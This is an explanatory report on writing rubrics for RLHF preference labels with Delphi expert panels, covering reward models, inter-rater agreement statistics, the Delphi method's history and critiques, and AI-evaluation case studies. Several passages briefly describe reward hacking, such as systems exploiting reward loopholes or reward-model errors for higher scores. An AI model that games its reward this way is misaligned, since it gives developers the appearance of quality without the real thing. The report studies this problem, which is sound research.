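# Using Delphi panels to write rubrics for the preference labels that train reward models

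## Preference labels, reward models and the measurement of agreement

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgements of the models' outputs. Developers use it mainly for large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which first learn to predict text and then need further training to answer requests well. For some requests, a program can check the result, for example by running tests on code. No such check exists for a letter of condolence or a summary of a family dispute, so developers show people two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. Each recorded choice is a preference label. A reward model is trained on many of these labels to score new responses.

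*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces learning from preferences to two groups who independently proposed in 2011 that a learning system could infer its goal from comparisons between behaviours. Until then, engineers usually had to specify the goal as a numerical reward, and learning systems tended to exploit loopholes in it, for instance by leaving a game early to avoid losing points.

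In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) divides the current method into four steps. Raters rank responses by some criterion, such as harmfulness. If several raters judged the same item, the developer combines their judgements, often by majority vote. The developer then trains a reward model on the results and uses its scores to adjust the language model. Some methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the labels.

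### Comparing two responses

Nathan Lambert, who wrote a textbook on RLHF, gives a typical pair of responses in *Lecture 2* of the accompanying course. The prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. One response explains that molecules in the air scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones; the other mentions light, the atmosphere "and stuff". A rater picks the explanation, and the label consists only of that choice. Developers collect so many comparisons because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

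Many projects ask annotators to grade how much better the preferred response is. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a public dataset of over 40,000 comparisons from NVIDIA, used six grades from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", with no option for a tie. Developers often reduce such grades to a simple choice between the two responses before training. Preference labels are relative. Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that both responses may be wrong, in which case the label marks only the less bad one.

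### The Bradley-Terry model

To get from choices to scores, most reward models rely on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(A over B | x) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

- x is the prompt, and A and B are two responses to it.
- P(A over B | x) is the probability that a rater who sees x picks A.
- r(x, A) and r(x, B) are the reward model's scores for the two responses.
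- σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number z into a probability between 0 and 1.
- e is the constant 2.718.

If the two scores are equal, the formula gives each response a 0.5 probability of winning. If A scores one point higher, it wins with probability 0.73, and if it scores two points higher, with probability 0.88. Adding five to both scores changes nothing, because the probabilities depend only on the difference between them. A score of 3 therefore has no meaning by itself. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, an earlier NVIDIA dataset, add that such scores are comparable only between responses to the same prompt.

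The reward model is usually a language model whose final layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number, the score r. Training adjusts the model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) for each pair, where σ is the logistic function. If the model scores A one point above B, the penalty is 0.31 when the rater chose A and 1.31 when the rater chose B. In the second case, the next adjustment moves the two scores closer together or reverses their order.

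Disagreement among raters shrinks the gap that the model fits between two answers' scores. If seven of ten raters choose answer A, the best-fitting gap for that pair alone is 0.85; if nine choose A, it is 2.2. The model therefore treats a split vote as a small difference in quality. The difference may be small, but three raters may also have misunderstood the instructions or wanted something else from the answer, and the formula has no term for why they disagreed. Lambert calls the model "a useful approximation, not a law of nature".

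### How the scores steer training

The simplest way to use a reward model is to generate many responses to a prompt, often ten to thirty, and train the language model on the one with the highest score. Lambert calls this rejection sampling in his lecture. Best-of-N sampling selects a response in the same way but doesn't train the model. The system generates N responses to a user's prompt and shows the user the one with the highest score.

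Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model itself, step by step, towards higher scores. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the objective as the average score minus a penalty, τ × KL(π, π_ref), where π is the model in training and π_ref is a copy from before this stage. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the two models' output probabilities differ, and τ sets the weight given to that difference. Without the penalty, the model can drift towards responses that score higher by exploiting errors in the reward model but are no better.

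*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-stage training recipe from Amazon that puts mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers, near the start and RLHF at the very end. The team put RLHF last because they judged its preference reward the easiest to game and wanted to expose the model to it as briefly as possible. The RLHF stage still raised the model's win rate on a creative-writing test from 38.6 to 53.0 percent. The team commissioned no new human labels for any stage. Lambert reports that many teams new to RLHF also avoid collecting their own labels, and use AI feedback or ready-made reward models, because human labels are so expensive and hard to organise.

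### Anonymous crowds and written rubrics

In anonymous crowd labelling, many paid workers judge the comparisons. They do not know or speak to one another and get only written instructions. A developer normally buys the work from a vendor after the two agree on the instructions. Lambert's example of a small contract costs about 500,000 dollars and runs for six weeks. The early batches serve partly as calibration, and more of them are discarded than of the later ones.

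Real projects only approximate the pure form. Over 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions labelled HelpSteer3, with three to five people labelling each pair. The vendors required a relevant degree for science questions and work experience for code, and one of them, Scale AI, runs moderated discussion channels for its workers. Still, workers in such projects mostly learn the task from a document.

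That document is the rubric, the written criteria and examples that tell raters how to judge. Some studies call it guidelines. This report uses "rubric" in that sense, but the word has recently also come to mean a list of weighted criteria that a program applies to each response, adding up the results to form the reward directly. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) covers this second use.

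The HelpSteer3 guidelines contain both vague and precise criteria. For the top helpfulness grade, a response must be "completely aligned with the spirit of what the prompt was asking for". Two careful raters can disagree about whether a response meets that standard. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, note that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. The guidelines are more precise about an example in which a user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. One response correctly names Spain but gives the wrong date and city, while the other gives the right date and city but names England. Raters must prefer the first response, although it contains two errors and the other contains one, because the user asked for the winner. Raters can learn from this example to weigh errors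 by their effect rather than their number, and can apply that rule to other pairs.

### Measuring agreement

Inter-rater agreement is how often, or how closely, different raters' judgments of the same items match. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the percentage of items to which two raters gave the same label. It includes agreement by chance, because two raters would give some items the same label even if they never read the responses.

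Cohen's kappa, a measure for two raters, subtracts that luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means the raters agree less often than expected by chance. Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, explain p_e by supposing that each rater tosses a weighted coin for every item, and that the coin lands on A as often as that rater actually chose A. The rate at which the two raters' coins match is p_e.

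Take two raters who label 100 pairs and agree on 80. The table works the sum for two versions of that result.

| | Each rater picks A for 70 pairs | Each rater picks A for 50 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Both pick A | 60 | 40 |
| Both pick B | 20 | 40 |
| They differ | 20 | 20 |
| Observed agreement | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Chance agreement | 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.22 / 0.42 = 0.52 | 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60 |

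The raters disagree equally often in both columns, but kappa is lower on the left because raters who both favour A agree more often by chance. The right-hand column is more typical of preference labels, since the order of the two responses is usually arbitrary and A wins about half the time. Kappa then equals twice the proportion of agreement minus one, so 70 percent agreement gives 0.40. The estimate is also imprecise with a sample of 100 pairs, where the 95 percent confidence interval around the kappa of 0.60 runs from about 0.44 to 0.76.

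Kappa can be very low when nearly all the labels are the same, even if the raters almost always agree. *ragR* (2026) reports a test of question-answering software in which two raters differed on one statement in 30 and had a kappa of 0. One of them had marked every statement "supported", so the agreement expected by chance equalled their actual agreement. Anyone who saw only the kappa would think the raters were guessing, which is a good reason to print the percentage agreement next to it.

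Fleiss' kappa extends the calculation to more than two raters. For each item, it calculates the share of rater pairs that agree. If five raters split four to one, six of the ten pairs agree, so the share is 0.6. The measure averages these shares over all items, then corrects for agreement expected by chance, using how often the raters as a group chose each label.

Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, α = 1 − D_o / D_e. It can handle missing labels and several kinds of scale, and on a graded scale it can count a near miss as less serious than a reversal. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, treats alpha as equal to Cohen's kappa for two raters who sort items into categories. This is only approximately right because, as Vanbelle and colleagues explain, alpha assumes that both raters have the same chance of choosing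 each category, and it corrects for sample size. For the left-hand column of the table, alpha is 0.53 and kappa is 0.52.

For scores on a numerical scale, the appropriate measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the items rather than from the raters or random error. If responses differ from one another with a variance of 1, and raters and random error add another 1, the ICC is 0.5. The ICC has several versions, which differ in two ways that can change what a result means. The first is whether the ICC describes a single rater or the average of several. Averaging five raters in this example cuts their share of the variance to 0.2 and raises the ICC to 0.83, even though the individual raters are no more consistent. The second is whether the raters represent a larger population or are the only raters of interest,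 as in the versions James lists as ICC(3,1) and ICC(3,k). An excellent ICC of this last kind for a panel doesn't show how anyone else would score.

Researchers often describe ranges of kappa with words such as "moderate" or "substantial", but James stresses that no thresholds are generally accepted. Readers learn more from how a figure was produced than from these words. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, of 0.268 among four raters per pair on open-ended requests. HelpSteer3 reports 0.890 on the same kind of measure. Better recruits and a fuller rubric may explain part of the difference. But for HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues kept only the three labels on each pair that agreed best, and discarded the pair if even those three were far apart. If five raters simply chose between A and B, at least three would always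 agree, so such a filter would turn a three-to-two split into unanimity.

HelpSteer2 shows how hard it is to isolate a rubric's effect on agreement. Weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the team clarified how its guidelines applied to difficult cases. But over the same period the team also added human reviews, kept only the three closest labels out of as many as five, and dropped annotations from raters who often disagreed with the others. A last round of filtering raised kappa to 0.791, by which point the team had removed about half of all annotations.

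### Reliability and validity

Ratings are reliable if repeated or independent ratings give the same result, and valid if they capture the intended quality. All the measures above concern reliability.

Suppose that two raters compare 100 pairs of answers, each containing a fluent answer with a factual error and a clumsy answer that is correct. The rubric asks for the more accurate answer, but the raters check no facts and choose the fluent one every time. They agree on all 100 pairs, and if the fluent answer appears first in half of them, their kappa is 1. Yet every label is wrong, and a reward model trained on these labels will give high scores to fluency. Adding raters with the same habit would make the labels look more reliable, but they would still be wrong. This case is extreme, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists choosing a fluent wrong answer among the usual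 errors in preference data and gives fact-checking and expert labels as remedies.

A rater can also be consistent about the wrong thing. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative". That rater will give the same pair the same label next month, so a consistency check won't detect the mistake. Inconsistency also damages labels. When the same researchers removed the least consistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. Reliability still matters, because labels that change at random cannot track any quality well. But a rise in agreement needs a separate check against something outside the group, such as verified facts or the judgement of people who know the subject.

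Whether agreement is the right aim depends on the raters' role. Coyne argues that it makes sense when they apply the designers' standard to new cases or report on a matter of fact. If they represent a public with differing views, a high kappa may just mean that the sample was too narrow. Anyone who writes a rubric to make raters agree assumes that one standard should govern the task. Few would object to that assumption for the football question, but it needs a defence for a request for advice on a divorce.

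### The proposal

One proposed remedy for disagreement is to have a small panel write the rubric by the Delphi method. *Evaluating Quality of Gaming Narratives Co-created with AI* (2025) describes this method as repeated rounds of questionnaires to experts with controlled feedback. The panel members label the same pairs independently, see anonymous feedback on where they differed, revise the rubric and repeat until their agreement is high. Developers would then train a reward model on labels made with that rubric, hoping it will score responses better than one trained on anonymous crowd labels.

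The two questions here are whether agreement rises from round to round and whether the gain holds among raters outside the panel, who have only read the rubric.

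## The Delphi method and tests of whether its consensus is real

The RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the United States Air Force, developed the Delphi method early in the Cold War to get expert estimates on questions that lacked good data. RAND researchers first looked for better statistical ways to combine separate opinions. Dalkey writes in *The Delphi Method* (1969) that he and his colleague Olaf Helmer added a step in 1953, in which they sent the experts a summary of the group's answers and asked everyone to answer again. The method is named after the Greek oracle, which Dalkey thought somewhat misleading because there is nothing mysterious about the procedure.

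### The bombing estimates

The Air Force sponsored the original study, Project Delphi. According to *The Delphi Method* (Linstone and Turoff, 1975), experts took the role of a Soviet strategic planner, chose targets in American industry and estimated how many atomic bombs would cut munitions output by a set amount. The alternative was to collect a great deal of data and run computer models almost too large for the machines of the time, and the results would still have depended on guesses about Soviet intelligence and policy.

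Dalkey and Helmer (1963) published their account about ten years later. Mukherjee (2017), in *Making a risky decision without data to guide you?*, describes the panel and its estimates. Seven experts took part: four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. They estimated how many 20-kiloton bombs would reduce American output to a quarter of its level. Each expert received data on production, budgets and target locations, and the panel went through five rounds about a week apart.

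In the first round, the estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs, with a median of 200. By the fifth round, they ranged from 167 to 360, with a median of 276. The highest estimate had gone from 100 times the lowest to about twice the lowest.

Nobody learned the right answer, so the study shows that seven experts came to agree, but not whether they got closer to the truth. Mukherjee adds that the experts could have talked to one another in the weeks between rounds, which would have broken the anonymity.

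The study stayed out of public view because of its subject, and the method became widely known only after Gordon and Helmer used it in 1964 to forecast developments in science, automation, space and weapons. Dalkey guessed in 1969 that researchers had completed, started or planned well over a hundred Delphi studies. Linstone and Turoff thought the number might have passed a thousand by 1974.

*Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes the form of the Delphi method that became standard, which uses four questionnaires. After each one, the organiser calculates the interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the panel's answers, and invites anyone outside it to defend or reconsider their answer.

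### What each feature is for

Dalkey had three complaints about face-to-face meetings. The people who talk most have the most influence, though how much someone talks is only weakly related to what they know. Much of the discussion is what he called noise, talk that serves the interests of the members or the group and doesn't help solve the problem. And people change their judgement to fit the group's, as Solomon Asch's experiments on conformity had shown.

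Anonymity keeps a dominant member from swaying the panel, because panellists answer by questionnaire and don't know which answer came from the most senior person. Repeated rounds let them change their minds without publicly abandoning a position. Controlled feedback cuts out noise, because the organiser decides what passes between panellists and usually sends only the median and quartiles, sometimes with a few edited reasons.

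Dalkey meant the statistical summary to relieve the pressure to conform. The organiser takes the median of the panellists' final answers, so every answer counts towards the result and nobody has to give way for the group to finish, even if opinions still differ widely. A panel that must continue until agreement is high, as in the proposal for writing rubrics, loses this protection against pressure to conform.

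Experiments slightly favoured anonymous rounds over discussion. In Dalkey's first experiment, ten graduate students working at RAND answered 20 factual questions in two groups of five, with each group using discussion for half the questions and questionnaires for the rest. The questionnaire median was closer to the truth on 13 questions, and the discussion group's consensus was closer on the other 7. If each method were equally likely to be closer, a split at least this uneven would still occur about a quarter of the time.

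In his second experiment, 23 people answered 20 questions alone, saw the group's median and quartiles, and answered again. They then discussed the questions in groups of two or three. The anonymous feedback improved the median on eight questions and worsened it on four. The discussion then improved it on nine and worsened it on eight.

A 1966 study by Campbell gave a much clearer result. Graduate students forecast 16 economic indicators, and the Delphi groups did better than the discussion groups on 13 of them and worse on 2. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, a critical review that RAND itself published, called this a comparison with a straw man, because the discussion groups had no leader and had to spend a fixed time on each indicator whether or not they had finished. Sackman also cites a 1970 study by Farquhar in which face-to-face groups estimated a complex software task substantially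 better than Delphi groups did. Sackman concluded that neither format is better in general, and the results support him.

### When to stop

Organisers usually declare consensus when a certain share of the answers falls within a set range. Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer, in a chapter of Linstone and Turoff's collection, give the example of an interquartile range of no more than two units on a ten-unit scale. They objected that such a rule discards information. If half the panel scores an item 2 and the other half scores it 8, organisers following the rule would record only a lack of consensus, even though the panel holds two firm and opposed opinions.

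They proposed stopping when the answers are stable, meaning that the distribution of scores hardly changes from one round to the next. To measure the change, the organiser counts how many people gave each score in each round, then adds up the differences between the two rounds, ignoring signs. One person who moves from 6 to 7 adds two to the total, a loss at 6 and a gain at 7, so the organiser halves the total and divides it by the size of the panel. The chapter works through an example with one item that 21 people rated.

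| | Rounds 1 to 2 | Rounds 2 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of differences | 12 | 4 |
| Net number of people who moved | 6 | 2 |
| Share of the panel | 28.6% | 9.5% |

Scheibe and her co-authors treated any change below 15 percent as stable. They chose that figure because about 15 percent of the people who already held the most common score still moved away from it in the next round, which they took as the level of random movement. They admitted that no statistical theory supported the figure. Under this rule, a panel of 21 counts as stable with up to three net movers. The measure also misses changes that cancel out, such as one person moving from 3 to 7 while another moves from 7 to 3.

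A panel can meet one rule and fail the other. If nobody on the panel split between 2 and 8 changes their answer, the panel is stable but will never reach consensus. A panel can also meet the consensus rule while its members are still changing their answers. Eight of the nine items in the study had become stable by the third round. On the ninth, the share of the panel that changed their answers rose from 24 to 33 percent.

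Many organisers fix the number of rounds. Sackman found that convergence typically levelled off after three or four rounds, and cited the forecaster Martino's advice that in many cases a panel gains nothing by going beyond two. More rounds can also make the answers less accurate. In Dalkey's four-round experiment with the ten graduate students, the answers were most accurate in the second round and got worse after that.

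### Convergence and accuracy

Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, reports that answers nearly always converge over successive rounds. To test whether they also improve, he and his colleagues at RAND in 1968 asked students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, almanac questions with known answers, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965 or how many women served in the Marines at the end of the Second World War. The students did not know the answers but knew enough to make a reasonable guess. Their first answers to the same question often differed by a factor of 10,000.

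For 220 questions, Dalkey compared the group's median answer before and after feedback. The median became more accurate on 89, stayed the same on 80 and became less accurate on 51. Losses did not outnumber gains in any of the 11 groups, a pattern that would rarely occur by chance. Still, the net gain was 38 questions, or about one in six, and Dalkey noted that accuracy improved much less than agreement did.

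The reason is that the group's median and the truth both pull on people's answers when they revise them, but the median pulls much more strongly. Dalkey found this by plotting the size of each change against how far the first answer was from the median and how far it was from the truth.

That pull cannot improve the median by itself, because the median changes only if somebody crosses it. Suppose five people answer 10, 20, 30, 80 and 200. The median is 30. If everyone then moves halfway towards it, the answers become 20, 25, 30, 55 and 115. The spread has halved, but the median is still 30.

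Dalkey could explain only part of the improvement in the second round. Panellists who kept their first answer had usually been more accurate than those who changed it. As the others moved towards the group's average, the average moved towards the answers of those who had not changed, and so in most cases towards the truth. But the second-round results were better than this process could explain. Dalkey supposed that the panellists had some knowledge that their first answers had not used, and that a second look somehow brought it out.

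Dalkey's data also show when agreement is a sign of accuracy. In the first round, before anyone saw the others' answers, the average error rose in proportion to the spread of the answers. Groups that agreed more were therefore closer to the truth on average, although the spread was a poor guide to the error on any single question (the correlation was 0.26). After feedback, the same amount of agreement went with a larger error, and Dalkey concluded that the groups had converged too much. Independent agreement is thus better evidence of accuracy than agreement after feedback, some of which arises only because people saw the feedback.

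Dalkey suggested telling each panellist only their own percentile in the group, to give them a reason to think again but no number to aim at. Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970) tried this in *The Delphi Method, IV* and found no improvement over the median and quartiles. In one of the 1968 experiments, panellists whose answers lay outside the interquartile range wrote down their reasons, and the organisers passed a summary to the group, but the group's accuracy improved no more than that of a control group that saw only the numbers.

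Two changes looked more promising. When Dalkey and colleagues added a relevant fact to the feedback, accuracy rose by a statistically significant amount, and people changed more of their answers. In another experiment, 30 people gave a low, a middle and a high estimate for each question instead of a single number. The median improved on ten questions and got worse on one. This was the best result of the series, but the experiment had no control group.

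These findings rely on almanac questions, which have correct answers that the panellists do not know. This limits how far the findings apply to preference labels, because there may be no correct answer about which response to a prompt is more helpful. If there is none, panellists may still move towards the panel's median, but possibly nothing else would bring them into agreement.

### Invented feedback

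Organisers can directly test how much a group influences its members by showing them a made-up group result. Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer did this with a class of transport planners, who were rating nine goals from 1 to 9 for a proposed link between a city centre and its suburbs. After the first round, the class seemed to agree fairly well on how to rate one of the goals, keeping construction and running costs down. The organisers then sent back a false distribution for that goal, with a markedly different average, and true distributions for the rest.

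In the second round, some people moved towards the false average. The organisers then showed the class its real second-round scores, and most of the shift disappeared in the third round, although the scores stayed slightly lower than at the start. Scheibe and her co-authors think many people felt free to return to their first opinion because they saw the group apparently moving back towards it.

The experiment covers one goal and one class, with no comparison group that saw the true scores throughout, so its results can't be used to estimate how large the effect usually is. It does show that people will move towards a consensus that does not exist. The return in the third round suggests that many of them had still held their original views when they changed their scores.

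A questionnaire at the end of the exercise supports this, since the people who had conformed most closely to the majority tended to be less satisfied with the results. The researchers worried that anonymity had let participants give in "only on paper", and that they might later return to their original views. They partly blamed the speed of the exercise, in which the class saw mostly charts of scores and few written reasons. If they are right, high agreement in the final round may not last after the panel ends.

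In another chapter of the same book, Mulgrave and Ducanis studied which participants change their answers. They ran three rounds with 98 graduate students, most of them schoolteachers. The more dogmatic students changed their answers more often, which was the opposite of what the researchers expected. Their explanation was that dogmatic people look for an authority, and the group's median was the only one available.

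Their figures also show that students changed their answers more often when those answers fell outside the interquartile range. Between rounds, the students learned only what the others had said. In the second round, across four kinds of question, they changed between 51 and 76 percent of answers outside the range, against 13 to 30 percent of those inside it. One kind of question concerned what society's values ought to be, and the researchers counted every student as a full expert on it. Even on these questions, students outside the range changed 59 percent of their answers in the less dogmatic group and 72 percent in the more dogmatic one.

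### Sackman's criticism and the replies

Sackman reviewed about 150 Delphi studies and recommended that companies and governments stop using the conventional method until it had a scientific basis. Much of his criticism concerns vague questions, the lack of a clear definition of an expert, and samples that don't represent any defined population. But his main objection is to the consensus itself, which he called "specious".

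Sackman used "authentic consensus" to mean agreement that people reach by learning from one another and arguing the matter out. He argued that Delphi panellists come to agree for other reasons. They can see from the median which answer is "correct", since they know the organisers will publish it as the group's best estimate. Anyone who holds out may put the rest through another tedious round. Each round's answers also depend on feedback from the previous round, so the panellists who finally agree are not independent judges.

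Sackman compared Delphi panels to an experiment that Muzafer Sherif published in 1936. People sat in a dark room and looked at a single point of light, which seemed to drift because the eye had nothing to compare it with. Alone, they gave very different estimates of how far it had moved. In groups of two or three, hearing one another's estimates, they settled on a common figure within three sessions, even though the light had not moved. Sherif could also shift the estimates in either direction with a suggestion. Sackman thought that Delphi panels converge in the same way and at about the same speed.

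The comparison fits the false-feedback experiment well, but Dalkey's almanac questions less so. If panellists only drifted towards the median, the median would not change, yet in Dalkey's groups it did, more often for the better. So Delphi feedback does more than impose a norm, at least where panellists half-remember the facts. Sackman also went beyond his evidence in suggesting that most Delphi results are probably unreliable, since, as he acknowledged, he had not surveyed all the applications.

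Linstone and Turoff defended the method by blaming its failures on bad practice. They wrote that when organisers ignore disagreements, discouraged dissenters drop out, which leaves an artificial consensus. A well-run Delphi has a phase to explore the reasons for disagreements. They also called some of the usual complaints beside the point. For example, it is hard to choose good members for any committee, and critics often treat one failed design as typical of all Delphis.

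The method shouldn't be judged by its worst users, but this defence also needs evidence that exploring the reasons for a disagreement leads to better answers. Dalkey's one controlled test of sharing reasons among panelists found no gain in accuracy. Linstone and Turoff conceded that researchers had done few controlled experiments, and that most evaluations were by-products of studies done for other purposes.

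### Whether a second panel would agree

A convincing consensus should not depend on who happened to be on the panel. Dalkey compared this reliability to the reproducibility of an experiment. Another analyst who uses the same method with different experts should get similar results. To measure reliability, he drew pairs of groups at random from his students' answers and calculated how closely the medians of each pair matched over 20 questions. The match improved roughly linearly as group size increased from 3 to 11. The average error of the median also fell as groups grew, and was still falling at 29 members, the largest size he tried.

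By that measure, a panel of three or five is a weak guide to what another panel would say. Dalkey's figures probably also overstate how closely real panels would match. He drew his groups at random from one pool of students, and he remarked that hardly anyone picks a small advisory group at random from everyone who could serve on it. Organisers choose people they know, or people who work together, and two panels chosen this way may differ by much more than two random samples would. What panel members have in common also affects an agreement score, which is a separate statistical problem.

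Two studies that Sackman describes come closer to comparing different panels. Bedford asked 25 housewives and 26 experts in communications and related fields about the future of communication services in the home, over two rounds, and found remarkably few differences between the two groups. Reisman and colleagues had laymen and experts rate 250 social services in Cleveland, and the two sets of ratings correlated highly.

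Sackman used these results to argue that Delphi's experts are no better than anyone else. The results could also support the method, since very different people produced similar answers. But if Bedford's two groups saw a common summary between rounds, that feedback could have made their answers alike. Sackman also suspected that short, general questions about the future draw out stereotypes, which housewives and experts may well share.

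Feedback within a panel does not bring separate panels closer together. The five people above had a median of 30. If a second panel had a median of 90, and everyone moved halfway towards their own panel's median, the spread in each panel would halve and either one would report much more agreement, but the medians would still be 30 and 90. Only a comparison between the panels, or with people who sat on neither, would reveal the gap.

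## Delphi rounds in AI evaluation and how they would carry over to preference rubrics

AI researchers have begun to use Delphi panels when a program can't supply the standard an evaluation needs. The examples closest to preference rubrics concern exam questions, computer code and medical text. None of them collected preference labels, and they differ in how much of the original Delphi method they kept.

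### Rating how demanding a question is

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 rubrics to predict which questions an AI model would answer correctly. Each rubric covers one kind of demand, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of the natural sciences, and describes levels from 0 (none) to 5 (very high), with three example questions per level. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, applied the rubrics to more than 16,000 questions, so the team had to check whether it rated questions as people would.

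Five of the paper's authors rated a sample of 900 questions, with three people rating each one independently. They then held what they call a Delphi consensus meeting. If the highest and lowest ratings for a question were two or more levels apart, they discussed it until they agreed. Otherwise they took the majority rating, which always exists because three ratings on two neighbouring levels must include two that match.

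Before the meeting, agreement among the raters averaged 0.83 on the r_WG index. It ranged from 0.70 for knowledge of the social sciences to 0.91 for knowledge of the natural sciences. For each item, the index is

r_WG = 1 − s² / σ²

- s² is the variance of the raters' scores for that item.
- σ² is the variance expected from raters who pick every level equally often. With six levels, it is 2.92.

Ratings of 2, 3 and 3 give 0.89, and ratings of 2, 3 and 4 give 0.66. Researchers generally treat anything above 0.7 as good agreement, but raters can exceed that by chance. If two people rated every question 3 or 4 by tossing a coin, they would match half the time, which scores 1, and be one level apart the other half, which scores 0.83, so their average would be 0.91. Their kappa, which corrects for chance, would be about 0.

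After the meeting, the team compared the agreed ratings with GPT-4o's and found an average r_WG of 0.86. One passage in the paper calls this figure a Spearman correlation, which measures whether two raters put items in the same order, but the methods section and results table give it as r_WG.

The study can't show whether the discussion made the five raters more consistent, because nobody rated new questions alone after the meeting. The difference between 0.83 and 0.86 doesn't measure the meeting's effect either, since 0.83 comes from comparing people with one another and 0.86 from comparing their joint verdict with a model. The raters also knew who held which opinion, so the meeting lacked the anonymity that Dalkey considered essential.

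The team had finished the rubrics before this exercise, and the meeting settled ratings rather than wording, but it showed why the raters had disagreed. Some raters, mainly those whose main everyday language is not English, had misread words. Some questions were beyond the raters' knowledge, and some ratings reflected cultural differences. A few ratings made no sense even to the raters who gave them, perhaps because they were tired. Clearer wording would help with the misread words but probably not much with the rest.

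### Ranking code over three anonymous rounds

Arvan, De Silva and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies*, stayed closer to the original Delphi method. Researchers have many ways to measure how hard code is to understand, such as timing people or asking them to rate it. The team needed a trustworthy ranking to test these measures against. Five professional software engineers, all from the team's networks, ranked eight Java methods of about 20 lines each from easiest to hardest.

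In the first round, each engineer worked alone, describing what every method did and giving reasons for their ranking. In the second, the engineers saw anonymised summaries of one another's answers and a list of the methods they had ranked in opposite orders, with the reasons on each side. In the third, they discussed the remaining conflicts anonymously in an online forum. A moderator kept the discussion going but did not comment on their judgements. The team had decided in advance to stop after three rounds, or earlier if all five rankings were identical.

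Eight methods make 28 possible pairs, and the table shows how the engineers ordered them.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five gave the same order | 13 | 17 | 21 |
| Some gave an order, others a tie | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| At least two gave opposite orders | 13 | 10 | 4 |
| Kendall's W | 0.736 | 0.847 | 0.934 |

Kendall's W measures how closely several rankings match, and 1 means they are identical. Five people ranking at random would have an average W of 0.2. If ties are ignored, the rise in W means the average correlation between two engineers' rankings went from about 0.67 to 0.92.

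Only the first-round figure describes independent judgements. All three rounds also used the same eight methods, so nobody knows whether the engineers would have agreed about a ninth. That didn't matter for Arvan and colleagues, who only needed to rank those eight, but a rubric has to work on pairs the panel has never seen.

The team encouraged consensus but did not require it, and averaged the final rankings with four conflicts still unresolved. This preserved the protection against pressure to conform that Dalkey had built into the method. Data from 44 students also gave the ranking some support from outside the panel. Of the 14 measures taken, the time students needed to answer questions about a method's inputs and outputs matched the ranking best. The match is encouraging, but it may be partly luck, since it was the best of 14 and covered only eight methods.

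### Writing criteria for clinical summaries

A panel in *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) produced a rubric for other people to use. The rubric, called the PDSQI-9, has nine items on which doctors rate AI-written summaries of a patient's notes. The panel consisted of three physicians, two software developers, two data scientists, a computer scientist and a specialist in quality improvement.

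The panel worked in three rounds, which the paper calls a semi-Delphi process. It first adapted an older form for notes written by doctors, removing two items and adding one on citations and one on stigmatising language. It then wrote definitions and scoring instructions. Finally, the three physicians tried out the form, and the panel revised it until all three accepted the wording. The rounds were stages of drafting, not repeated judgements of the same summaries, so the study has no figures for agreement by round.

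Seven physicians from outside the panel then completed 779 evaluations. Besides the form, they had a live training session led by panel members, with three worked cases, and practice days when they could ask questions and raise disagreements. The team also checked their agreement on three more cases before the main work began.

The paper reports an ICC of 0.867 and a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.575 for the same ratings. The two differ mostly because this ICC, the ICC(3,k), measures the reliability of several raters' average score. The paper's table lists five evaluators, and an ICC of 0.867 for an average of five corresponds to 0.57 for a single rater, almost the same as the alpha. A developer who buys one label per pair should therefore expect reliability closer to 0.575 than to 0.867.

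Agreement varied greatly between items. Alpha was 0.765 for whether a summary cited its sources properly, which a rater can check, and 0.146 for whether it was comprehensible. At least half the comprehensibility scores were the maximum of 5, and alpha, like kappa, tends to be low when nearly all ratings are the same. That explanation is weaker for usefulness, which had a median score of 3 and an alpha of only 0.348. Of the nine items, usefulness is probably the closest to the general question of which response is better.

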